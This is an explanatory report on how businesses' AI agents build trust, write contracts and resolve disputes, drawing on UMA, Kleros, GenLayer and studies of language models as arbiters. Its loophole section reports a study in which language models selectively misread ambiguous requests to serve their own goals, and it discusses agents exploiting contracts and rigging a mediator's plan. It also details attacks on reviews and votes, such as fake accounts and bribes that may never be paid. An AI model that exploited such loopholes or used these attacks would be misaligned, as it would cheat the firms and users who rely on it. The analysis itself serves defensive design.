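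Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this attack, but an attacker can still raise an agent's average more slowly by submitting many perfect scores. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach an average of 90. Most agents in the registry had far fewer ratings, and the typical agent needed only one perfect score to reach 90. Submitting a review cost between about a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the network.

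The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source.

| Network | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no reviews left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
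| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since one company might open accounts for many unrelated customers. But on each network, at least 98.7% of reviews came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task, which also suggests a problem.

The standard's designers warn that fake accounts can distort the plain average, and they didn't intend it to be a measure of trust. They expect users to choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that no system for rating the reviewers existed yet.

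Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, although a firm could still buy from itself through another account. Taking the median instead of the average would make a single extreme rating harmless, but an attacker who can submit more than half the ratings would control the median.

*AgentValve* (2026) describes a defence in which each agent limits how much trust it extends to the agents it deals with, rather than relying on a count of reviewers. An attacker can create any number of false names that vouch for one another, but this doesn't increase the trust that honest agents have extended to the group. The drawback is that an honest newcomer must first persuade an established agent to trust it.

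### Keeping the contract and breaking the deal

Suppose a contract requires the dairy to lend the bakery "four truck hours a week". The dairy's agent could offer the hours between one and five in the morning, when the bakery has nothing to deliver. The dairy would then avoid the fine and keep the useful hours for itself.

Language models can find such loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gave models goals that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request, and the models selectively misread the request to suit their own goals. The study used requests rather than contracts, but an agent that reads a contract for its owner has the same motive to misread it.

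More detailed terms close some loopholes, but they take effort to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract covering actions would have to specify what every agent does in every possible situation. Its alternative is to transfer only rewards. If the bakery and the dairy each gave the other 40% of their payoff, the numbers would be as follows:

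| | Dairy lends | Dairy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery lends** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Lending is now the better choice for both, and nobody has to define what counts as lending. If the dairy's agent offered useless hours, the bakery would earn less, and so would the dairy. But the firms have to measure each other's earnings, and either could hide some of its income.

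### A mediator that takes sides

An agent that writes the mediator's plan can make the plan favour itself. Suppose that when both agents delegate, the mediator lends the bakery's hours every week but the dairy's in only 60% of weeks. The bakery then averages 1.2 and the dairy 2.4. The bakery's agent would still delegate, because it would get only 1 otherwise. The bias also lowers the joint payoff from 4 to 3.6.

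Since agents can always act for themselves, a public plan can't push the bakery below 1 for long. A mediator that secretly ignores its plan can do more damage. If it lends the bakery's hours and keeps the dairy's, the bakery gets 0 that week. When the plan involves random choices, the bakery's agent may need many weeks to tell cheating from bad luck. The two agents could instead generate the random numbers together by commit-reveal, so both can check every decision.

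In *CoopEval*, the mediator had to take the same action for every agent that delegated. This ruled out this kind of favouritism, so the results don't show whether language models would notice a biased plan. The restriction would also be inconvenient for real firms. If the dairy's only truck broke down, a mediator that had to treat both firms alike couldn't lend the bakery's hours while excusing the dairy for the week.

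## How is a dispute between agents decided?

A contract can set a fine for breaking a deal, but someone still has to decide whether a firm broke it. Suppose the bakery's and the dairy's agents have a contract for the stale bread that promises compensation if a truck arrives late, unless the bakery failed to load it "within a reasonable time". A program attached to the contract calculates the compensation, but the two agents report different results from it. They also disagree about when the truck left the bakery, which is a question of fact, and about whether the loading time was reasonable, which is a question of judgement.

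A referee can rerun a program but can't rerun last Tuesday, so these disagreements need different procedures.

### Disputes about a calculation

Suppose the program simulates a week of bread sales in a billion steps. The bakery's agent reports €300 and the dairy's agent reports €120. A referee could run the whole program, but this may be slow or expensive, especially on a blockchain, where many computers have to repeat the referee's work.

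In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described a procedure that leaves the referee with one step to check. The two agents agree on the program's starting state (everything in its memory) and disagree on its final state. They compare digital fingerprints of the state halfway through. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if they differ, it began in the first. The agents keep halving the disputed part until one step is left, and the referee carries out that step. With a program of only eight steps, a dispute might go like this:

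| Round | Agents compare the state after | Result | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 4 | Match | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | Step 6 | Differ | 5 and 6 |
| 3 | Step 5 | Match | 6 |

A billion steps take about 30 rounds, because doubling 1 thirty times gives slightly more than a billion.

A dishonest agent can't win, whatever it answers. In every round, the agents agree on the state where the disputed part begins and disagree on the state where it ends. The honest agent agrees only to correct states, so the disputed part always begins from a correct one. When only one step is left, the referee therefore gets the same result as the honest agent.

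The referee doesn't need to see the program's whole memory either. The agents compute each fingerprint from a tree of fingerprints. Those at the bottom each cover one value in memory, and each one above combines the two below it. With a million values in memory, about 20 extra fingerprints from the tree are enough to prove that one value belongs to the agreed state.

A liar can still delay the decision by about 30 hours if there are 30 rounds and each agent has an hour to answer before losing by default. Dividing the disputed part into 1,000 pieces each round would reduce the 30 rounds to three, but each answer would contain about 1,000 fingerprints.

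This procedure needs only one honest agent to produce the right answer, because the referee can pit that agent against each one that reports a different result. It would work even with nine liars and one honest agent, whereas a vote fails once liars have a majority.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results to it, settles disputes by a method of this kind. It treats a result as correct unless someone challenges it in time. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the current protocol, BoLD (short for Bounded Liquidity Delay), lets anyone take part in disputes, which the previous rules limited to approved participants.

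This also lets in people who only want to cause delay. If the defenders of a correct claim had to refute each false one separately, an attacker could hold up the result by posting many of them. BoLD handles all the competing claims together, which Arbitrum says limits the delay. It also requires a bond, a deposit that a party loses if its claim fails. Arbitrum gives 200 WETH, a token that tracks the price of Ethereum's currency, as an example of a bond large enough to discourage attacks and spam. Few people could afford that alone, so honest participants can pool their money.

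Halving works only if both agents run the same program on the same input and an honest rerun always gives the same result. Language models often can't guarantee identical results, which PBFT also requires. A referee also can't correct a false input this way. If the dairy's agent entered the wrong arrival time, the referee would only confirm that the program had processed that time correctly.

### Disputes about a fact

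To settle questions of fact, some systems accept a claim as true unless someone challenges it within a set time. This is called optimistic resolution. The best-known example is UMA, a blockchain service whose users include Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The times in the following steps come from *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

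1. Someone makes a claim and deposits a bond. The dairy's agent might claim that the truck left the bakery after nine o'clock.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge the claim, depending on the settings. If nobody does, the system accepts it.
3. If someone posts a bond and challenges the claim, holders of UMA's token vote on it by commit-reveal. Those who hold more tokens have more votes. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters who back the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.
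4. The winner gets its bond back, usually with part of the loser's.

Polymarket adds a stage before the vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains that a first challenge can restart the question, and a later one can send it to a different procedure. The restart lets someone replace an obviously wrong claim without a vote. A new claim typically arrived within 5 to 48 minutes of a restart, depending on the software version.

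According to Kota, about 1.5% of claims are disputed. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 claims in Polymarket's blockchain records, or about 1%. At either rate, the system rarely has to pay for a vote. Neither figure shows how many of the undisputed claims were true, because a false claim that nobody noticed would also go undisputed.

The meaning of a question can also change while people are betting on it. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official rule clarifications with exact timestamps on the blockchain. Most came after the system had requested an answer but before anyone had proposed one. Two firms that rely on such a system should therefore agree in advance who may clarify their contract and until when.

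Some questions that look factual require judgement. In 2025, people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Traders disagreed about whether this was a suit, and UMA's voters eventually decided it was not (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). More evidence would not have settled the dispute, because everyone could see what he had worn.

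### When a challenge pays

Optimistic resolution works only if someone is willing to challenge false claims. Suppose the dairy's agent makes a false claim and a challenger posts a bond of the same size. If the challenger wins, it gets its bond back plus a reward taken from the dairy's bond. If it loses, it forfeits its bond. Either way, it pays a fee that covers the evidence and the vote. The challenger may also have its own stake in the result, such as the compensation that the bakery would receive. On average, it gains

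chance of winning × (reward + own stake) − chance of losing × bond − fee

This is positive when

chance of winning > (bond + fee) ÷ (bond + reward + own stake)

The next table assumes that the reward is half the loser's bond.

| Bond | Fee | Challenger | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €10 | Outsider with no stake | 80% |
| €50 | €10 | Bakery, with €300 at stake | 16% |
| €500 | €10 | Outsider with no stake | 68% |
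| €500 | €10 | Bakery, with €300 at stake | 49% |
| €50 | €30 | Outsider with no stake | a challenge never pays |

Raising the bond encourages outsiders to challenge, because the reward grows while the fee stays the same. But it discourages the bakery, which has more to lose and was already willing to do so for the compensation. In the last row, the fee exceeds the reward, so an outsider would lose money even if it were certain to win.

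The calculation assumes that the challenger already suspects the claim, but finding a false claim takes work. With a bond of €50 and a fee of €10, an outsider that always wins earns €15 for each false claim it finds. If checking a claim costs €1, the outsider breaks even when one claim in 15 is false. If nearly everyone is honest, outsiders therefore have no financial reason to check, and an occasional liar may get away with it.

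People with a stake in the result can fill this gap. The bakery will check claims about its own bread, and traders on a prediction market will check a result that costs them money. False claims are most likely to go unnoticed when they do a little harm to many people.

An agent considering a lie makes a similar calculation. Suppose the dairy gains €300 if its false claim goes unchallenged, and any challenger would win. With a €50 bond, lying pays unless the chance of a challenge is above 86%. With a €300 bond, a 50% chance is enough to deter the dairy. Bonds should therefore grow with the amount in dispute, although honest claimants then have to tie up more money too.

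### Disputes about a judgement

Some systems use a jury for questions such as whether a loading time was reasonable. Kleros, a jury system that runs on Ethereum, has decided more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to Schuh (2026), in *Accord*. Schuh designed a rival system based on the same incentives. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, published slides on Kleros that give the example of a $500 disagreement between a client and a freelancer who know each other only online. Neither would take an anonymous person to court over that amount.

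The client puts the money in escrow, which means that a program holds it until the dispute is over. Kleros then works as follows.

1. One side submits the dispute to a court that specialises in the subject.
2. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token. Larger deposits improve a person's chance of selection, and one person can hold several votes on a panel.
3. The jurors study the evidence, vote by commit-reveal, and the answer with the most votes wins.
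4. Jurors who voted for the winning answer share the fees and the tokens that the other jurors forfeit.
5. Either side can appeal. Each appeal goes to a panel with twice as many members plus one, so a panel of 3 becomes 7 and then 15.

This relies on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, answers that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose them. If the evidence clearly shows that the bakery took five hours to load one truck, each juror can expect the others to see this, so an honest vote is also the safest. If the evidence is unclear, the safest vote is for whichever answer seems most popular, because Kleros rewards jurors for agreeing and has no separate way to check who was right.

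A juror can lose money by voting against the majority. Schuh works through an invented dispute over $2,000 in his own system, with three jurors and a fee of $5 each. Two jurors side with the client and one with the freelancer. The one in the minority loses 200 units of the court's collateral, and the other two earn $7 each plus a share of that loss. If a unit is worth a dollar, a juror who expects to be outvoted would lose $200 by voting honestly. The procedure takes about four days and costs the side that files the dispute $15.

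A larger panel costs more to bribe, and it may also rule more accurately. Schuh uses the standard jury formula, which assumes that jurors make mistakes independently. For panels of the sizes used in Kleros, the formula gives the following chances of a correct majority.

| Panel | Fees at €5 per juror | Each juror is right 80% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €15 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
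| 7 | €35 | 96.7% | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| 15 | €75 | 99.6% | 78.7% | 21.3% |

Appeals help most when jurors are fairly accurate but the first panel ruled wrongly by chance. If most people would misjudge the question, each appeal makes a wrong ruling more likely. Appeals also help less when jurors rely on the same misleading source.

The three rounds cost €125 in fees, which is a lot for a dispute over a few trays of bread. If the bakery has €300 at stake and must pay for its own appeal, the first appeal, at €35, is worth paying for only if the chance of a better ruling is above 12%, and the second, at €75, only if the chance is above 25%. A required appeal bond would raise both thresholds.

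### Language models as arbiters

Language models could decide such cases in seconds for very little money. Prediction markets are convenient for testing them because thousands of old questions have recorded answers. Kota gave three models 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange whose staff decide the outcomes. These were ordinary questions, not ones chosen because they had been disputed. For each question, the models received the same search results, with up to ten sources, and answered yes or no.

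| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority of the three models | 82.9% |
| Votes weighted by each model's confidence | 83.4% |
| Majority after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

The models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, Llama-3.3 was also wrong in 77% of cases. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

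The published figures don't support Kota's claim that persuasion caused the drop after discussion. The discussion changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, making 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right. That net loss of two can't explain a fall of about seven percentage points, so the models must have been less accurate in this test before they read one another's reasoning. The third model, GPT-4o, was right about 75% of the time in the first round, compared with 82% when tested alone, although both tests were supposed to use the same procedure. (The paper's description of the set-up names GPT-5 Nano instead.) Some other difference between the tests must be responsible, so they don't show whether discussion helps or harms.

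Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions, 79% of political ones, 66% of those about cryptocurrency and 58% of those about companies. Kota describes several kinds of failure:

- **Missing evidence.** Asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted a television show, all three models said no because the sources didn't mention him. He had hosted it.
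- **Confusion about time.** Asked whether a stock index had risen above a certain level, the models received only old forecasts. They treated the lack of later reports as proof that it had not.
- **Misreading the question.** Asked whether the word "star" appeared in the lyrics of an album, one model looked for a performer called Star.
- **A shared habit.** Asked about cuts in a budget law, all three found figures that pointed to yes. They answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

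An arbiter for the seven firms could easily make the mistake about time. If the search for evidence missed the gate's log, a model might conclude that the truck never arrived. Letting the arbiter answer "not enough evidence yet" would help, and Kota reports that an experimental UMA program has a similar answer, "too early".

A system can also pass hard cases to people. Kota checked whether agreement and confidence could identify them.

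| The three models' answers | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

Letting the models decide only the first group would settle 47% of the questions automatically and leave the rest to people. Twelve of the 563 answers would still be wrong, so the losing side would need a right of appeal. Confidence did not help when the models were split. Kota also set the threshold for high confidence using the same questions that produced the 97.9%, so the method needs a test on new questions before anyone relies on that figure.

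Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had since reached a final result. Each model searched the web and answered every question three times, and the researchers used each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%. GPT-4o reached 78.4%, and a version of it built for web search reached 71.4%.

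This score measures agreement with UMA, which may differ from the truth. If UMA's voters got the suit question wrong, a model would gain a point by giving the same wrong answer. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 questions, and the paper doesn't examine which side was right. The researchers also told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a model that ignored this instruction could have found the answer in later news reports.

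A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the questions, but its answer differed from UMA's on 11%.

Wen and colleagues then tested whether models could use a question's rules to predict that someone would later dispute it. Half the questions had been disputed, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. This doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports and that clear wording plays little part, because the models may have missed unclear wording. For now, operators can't rely on a model to identify the questions likely to be disputed before trading starts.

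Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may do better, but they would still need the right evidence, and what counts as a suit would still be open to disagreement.

### What agents that trade can use

Some existing procedures for people also cover purchases by agents. If an agent pays by card, the cardholder can ask the bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback). The seller can contest this with evidence, and the card network decides if the banks can't agree. A chargeback works well when an order never arrives, but less well when the agent orders the wrong thing, because the cardholder had given it permission to buy. Cryptocurrency payments generally have no chargeback, so a buyer who wants similar protection has to arrange escrow beforehand.

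Firms can instead name a human arbitrator in their contract, and courts in most countries will enforce the arbitrator's decision. Arbitrators have begun to use language models too. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator, which summarises the case and drafts a decision for review. It began with construction disputes argued only through documents and now also covers commercial cases, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that human arbitrators still make the final decisions at the AAA, and that it is unclear how much automation American arbitration law permits.

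An arbitrator first has to know what the parties agreed. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol to record this for agents. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an agent finds the terms before it pays and checks them against a digital fingerprint. The system records the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about which version applied, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the recorded one.

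The AAA acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". The protocol would also settle only part of the bread dispute. The agents could use it to prove that their contract said "within a reasonable time", but not when the truck left or how long loading should take.

The protocol requires much less than this description suggests. *The Standard*, a Legal Context Protocol draft from before the launch, requires a seller to publish only a link to its terms. The research firm Four Pillars found the same requirement in the published version. The fingerprint and the dispute procedure are optional. A fuller Legal Context Protocol sample file shows what a careful seller could include, such as the arbitration rules, the governing law and a contact address. If the dairy published only the link and later changed the document, the bakery might be unable to prove what the original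 terms were.

The launch announcement reproduced in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) names Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair among the founding contributors. It gives no figures for transactions or disputes, so it is evidence of interest in the protocol but not of its use.

Records of what agents did are at an earlier stage of development. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a draft dispute protocol from September, builds on logs of agents' browser activity that any outsider can check for tampering. The draft expires in March 2027 unless someone updates it. Even a log that no one has tampered with could still contain false entries.

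### The Internet Court

The Internet Court aims to decide disputes as well as record agreements. A group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched it in July 2026. It connects existing systems for identity, contracts, payment and escrow, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a commercial tie to one of its subjects. Disputes go to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA.

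GenLayer uses panels of validators, which are computers that each run an AI model. Its documents describe the following procedure.

1. The network draws a panel at random. GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* gives five as the usual size.
2. One validator, the leader, works through the case and proposes a result.
3. The others examine the case themselves and vote by commit-reveal. If a majority agrees with the leader, the result stands provisionally. If not, the network can choose a new leader or mark the case as undetermined.
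4. For a set time, anyone can post a bond and appeal. As GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains, each further appeal doubles the number of validators until there is a majority or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant gets a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose its bond.

Two GenLayer validators may word the same ruling differently, so a contract's developer has to choose how to compare their answers. The options are an exact match, a language model that compares the answers against written criteria, or a custom rule.

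GenLayer's documents differ about who hears an appeal. One page describes a new, larger panel, while another describes new validators joining the original ones. The difference could affect the result. If five validators vote unanimously and five more join them, the new validators can't form a majority unless at least one of the original five changes its vote, whereas a completely new panel could reverse the decision without any of the original votes.

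GenLayer justifies its panels by arguing that independent judges benefit from deciding by majority vote. In Kota's test, however, three models from different companies gained only half a percentage point by voting this way.

There is little evidence of real use. Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026), a listing of an early version from March 2026, describes software on a test network. If both agents agree on the outcome, the case closes immediately. Otherwise, the validators rule for one side or leave the case undetermined. The listing showed four installations. The launch article in July didn't include the number of disputes the system had decided.

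COIN360 reported that the GenLayer Foundation had not confirmed whether rulings would be binding, or whether they could release money from escrow or reverse a payment. The Foundation also had not said which country's law would apply. Two firms can avoid some of these problems by putting the money in escrow before any dispute arises, with a program that pays whichever side wins.

If the damage exceeds the sum in escrow, the winner has to collect the rest from a person or a company. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The bakery's agent should therefore get a signed statement from the dairy before signing another contract with the dairy's agent. The statement should confirm that the dairy's agent acts on the dairy's behalf,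 and up to what amount.

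## How can a party capture or stall a dispute system?

If the dispute over the stale bread goes to a vote, the dairy's agent could win without being right by buying votes, bribing jurors, supplying misleading evidence, or dragging the case out until the bakery gives up. UMA's token holders vote on disputed results on Polymarket, and the platform itself has called one of those rulings premature.

### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

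In March 2025, about $7 million was riding on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April.

1. Someone proposed that the answer was "yes", although nobody had confirmed a deal. Proposing an answer required a bond of $750, about a hundredth of 1% of the sum traded.
2. Someone else challenged this, and UMA's token holders voted.
3. Polymarket published a clarification. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, it said that settling the market was too early because the two sides had not reached an agreement.
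4. The vote still came out as "yes". Between 24 and 25 March, the market's implied chance of a deal rose from 9% to 100%, as Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports.
5. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification, but it refused refunds because this "wasn't a market failure".

Reports differ on who caused this. ForkLog, relaying a post by the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts and had profited. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identified a holder with about 1.3 million tokens and found that nobody had made much money. The biggest winner gained about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000. Both reports could describe the same person if the 1.3 million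 tokens were in only one of the three accounts, but neither establishes this.

A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted "yes" too. UMA's supporters told CoinDesk that the vote wasn't an attack and that the system had worked as intended. The token holders followed the procedure, but their answer could still be wrong.

A less sinister explanation is also possible, though its source is weak. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, an unsigned repost, relays a claim that Polymarket published its clarification only after the voters had sealed their votes. If so, commit-reveal kept the voters from copying one another but also from correcting a mistake.

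### Terms that can be read in two ways

Unlike the minerals question, the dispute over whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit had no clear answer. Vague terms like "suit" make manipulation easier to carry out and harder to prove.

An attacker needs fewer votes to win when honest voters are already divided. If honest voters split 90 to 10 against the attacker's answer, the attacker needs more than 44% of all votes. If they split 55 to 45, it needs just over 9%.

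Manipulation is harder to prove because a voter who had bet on "no" could vote "no" without saying anything plainly false. Some traders alleged this had happened. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, but a question this vague might leave no evidence either way. Polymarket Guide's *Final Reflections*, part of a user-written guide, concludes that the voting process was followed but criticises Polymarket for not clarifying the question in time.

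Similar problems came up in 2026. A market with $345 million in trading stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as "permanent" peace, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Another market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. It did, but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* explains that one side went by the date of the sale and the other by the date it was confirmed.

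More precise terms help. According to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket's Response*, Polymarket changed its rules after a dispute over a NASCAR race, so that markets on later races settle only after the post-race inspection. The bakery and the dairy could likewise replace "within a reasonable time" with "within 60 minutes of the arrival time in the gate log". But nobody can foresee every case, and an attacker can learn from a precise term exactly which record to falsify.

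Someone can corrupt a ruling by altering the source that judges rely on. Polymarket relied on a research institute's map to decide bets on whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. In November 2025, someone edited the map to show a false Russian advance, which disappeared after the bet was settled, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. Honest judges who followed the rules would have given the wrong answer. Requiring a second independent source, or waiting a day before the result becomes final, would make this attack harder but would delay every payment.

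### What changed afterwards

In May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting app. In August, UMA's token holders approved a larger change, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), under which Polymarket can restrict who may propose answers, but UMA's voters still decide disputes.

UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* says that a person needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95% to join the list of approved proposers. Newcomers can build a record on markets that don't use the list, but anyone with a single mistake needs at least 21 proposals to qualify. Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* reports that few users supported the list in this form.

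In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). These are the company's own figures for a short period, and the mix of questions may have changed. The list might have prevented the minerals case, which began with a premature proposal. But if an approved proposer gave a false answer and someone challenged it, the same token holders would still decide the dispute.

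Complaints about the voting have continued. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. In October 2026, Polymarket began testing a system that can take answers from UMA, the data service Chainlink and other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gives 2 November as the tentative date for using it in new markets. A data feed can settle a question about a price without a vote, but it can't settle a question of interpretation, such as whether an outfit counts as a suit.

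### Voters who have bet on the result

UMA lets people vote on disputes in which they have money at stake. A Wall Street Journal investigation, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, more than 300 in total, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. The foundation that oversees UMA replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

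A voter with a stake in a dispute can still vote honestly. One member of a committee that votes on behalf of people who pool their tokens admitted that he routinely bet on disputes he was helping to decide. He argued that betting gave him a reason to research the disputes properly, while voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max". The group fired him over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied.

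A ban on voting by people with a stake in the outcome would be hard to enforce because most voters are anonymous and can bet through a second account. Checking identities would make the ban more effective, but some honest voters would leave, and a voter could still ask a friend to place the bet. It is therefore safer to assume that some voters have a stake in the outcome and to make a false ruling too expensive to be worthwhile.

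### When a false ruling pays

A dispute system is secure against selfish attackers if

cost of corrupting the ruling > chance of success × (amount in dispute + gains outside the system)

Suppose corrupting the ruling on the bread would cost the dairy €1,000 and would certainly work. With only €300 in dispute, the attack would lose money. But if an honest ruling would also lose the dairy a €2,000 punctuality bonus from the supermarket, it gains €2,300 from a false one. A stranger who has bet on the ruling could have a similar motive. The dispute system has a record of the €300, but it may have none of the bonus or the bet.

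On a prediction market, outside gains can be cheap to acquire. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that bets on the false answer cost almost nothing once the true one is clear. Before the minerals ruling, "yes" contracts cost 9 cents each, so an attacker could have bought 60,000 of them for $5,400 and received $60,000 after it. In practice, such a large purchase would have raised the price.

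The cost of corrupting a token vote is harder to estimate, because an attacker still owns the tokens after the vote and loses money only if their price falls. CoinDesk estimated that acquiring 1.3 million tokens would cost over $2 million, while the biggest winner gained $55,000. A voter with both that holding and that gain would still profit if the price fell by less than about 3%. Nobody has shown that the large holder and the biggest winner were the same person.

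Lambur argues that token holders want an honest system because a manipulated one would make their tokens worthless. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to what an attacker can gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the people who were cheated.

The amount at stake in the markets can also outgrow the value of the tokens used to settle their disputes. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes in March 2025, about 10 million would have made up half. At the price implied by CoinDesk's estimate, those would have cost roughly $15 million, although buying so many would have pushed the price up. The suit market had over $200 million in trading, but that overstates what an attacker could win, because trading volume counts the same contract each time someone resells it. However, votes with the same tokens also decide every other disputed market, so an attacker that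 bought a majority could profit from several false rulings at once.

Liu and colleagues propose checking each disputed market before accepting it for a vote. The system estimates how much someone could gain from a false ruling, for instance from the value of unsettled bets. It accepts the market only if controlling the vote would require forfeitable deposits worth at least that much. The estimate would miss bets on other platforms, so the system needs to add a safety margin. It also needs another way to settle the markets it turns away.

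### Drawing jurors at random

A random jury makes bought influence less reliable. In a vote open to all token holders, someone with 25% of the tokens always has at least 25% of the vote. If the system instead draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to their deposits, the same person may get most of the seats or none. The table shows an attacker's approximate chance of holding a majority on a panel, using a formula from Schuh, who designed the jury system Accord.

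| Panel | With 25% of deposits | With 40% | With 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors | 15.6% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 29.0% | 71.0% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 12.8% | 87.2% |

Large panels work well against an attacker that owns less than half the deposits, but they help an attacker that owns more than half. Small panels are cheaper, but an attacker with a quarter of the deposits could capture about one in six three-member panels by chance.

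Random selection also gives little protection after the draw. If the jurors' accounts are public, an attacker knows whom to bribe.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that the briber may never have to pay. Suppose a juror earns €5 for voting with the majority and loses €20 for voting against it. The evidence favours the bakery. The dairy's agent promises €26 to every juror who votes for the dairy, but only if the dairy loses. A juror whose own vote won't decide the case now faces these payoffs:

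| Juror's vote | The bakery wins | The dairy wins |
|---|---|---|
| For the bakery | €5 | −€20 |
| For the dairy | −€20 + €26 = €6 | €5 |

Voting for the dairy now pays better in both cases. If every juror sees this, the dairy wins unanimously, so the condition for the bribe isn't met and the dairy's agent pays nothing.

This is called the P+epsilon attack. In a simpler game where a losing vote just earns nothing, the briber must promise the normal reward, P, plus a little more, epsilon. Here the promise must also cover the €20 that a losing juror forfeits.

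The jurors have to believe the promise, so the dairy's agent could lock the money in a program that pays automatically. On a panel of seven, at most three jurors can vote for the dairy and still lose, so the agent needs to lock up only €78 to influence a €300 dispute. The attack can still fail if enough jurors care about being honest, and the agent then has to pay those who took the bribe.

Secret votes don't prevent this attack if they become public at the end, because the program can then read them. A juror can also prove its vote earlier by giving the briber the random number used to seal it. Keeping votes secret permanently would be better, but the system would also have to hide its payments to jurors, because a juror's reward reveals how it voted.

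The bakery could make the same promise to jurors who vote for it, but this wouldn't restore honest voting. A losing vote for either side would then earn €6 and a winning vote only €5, so each juror would try to vote with the minority.

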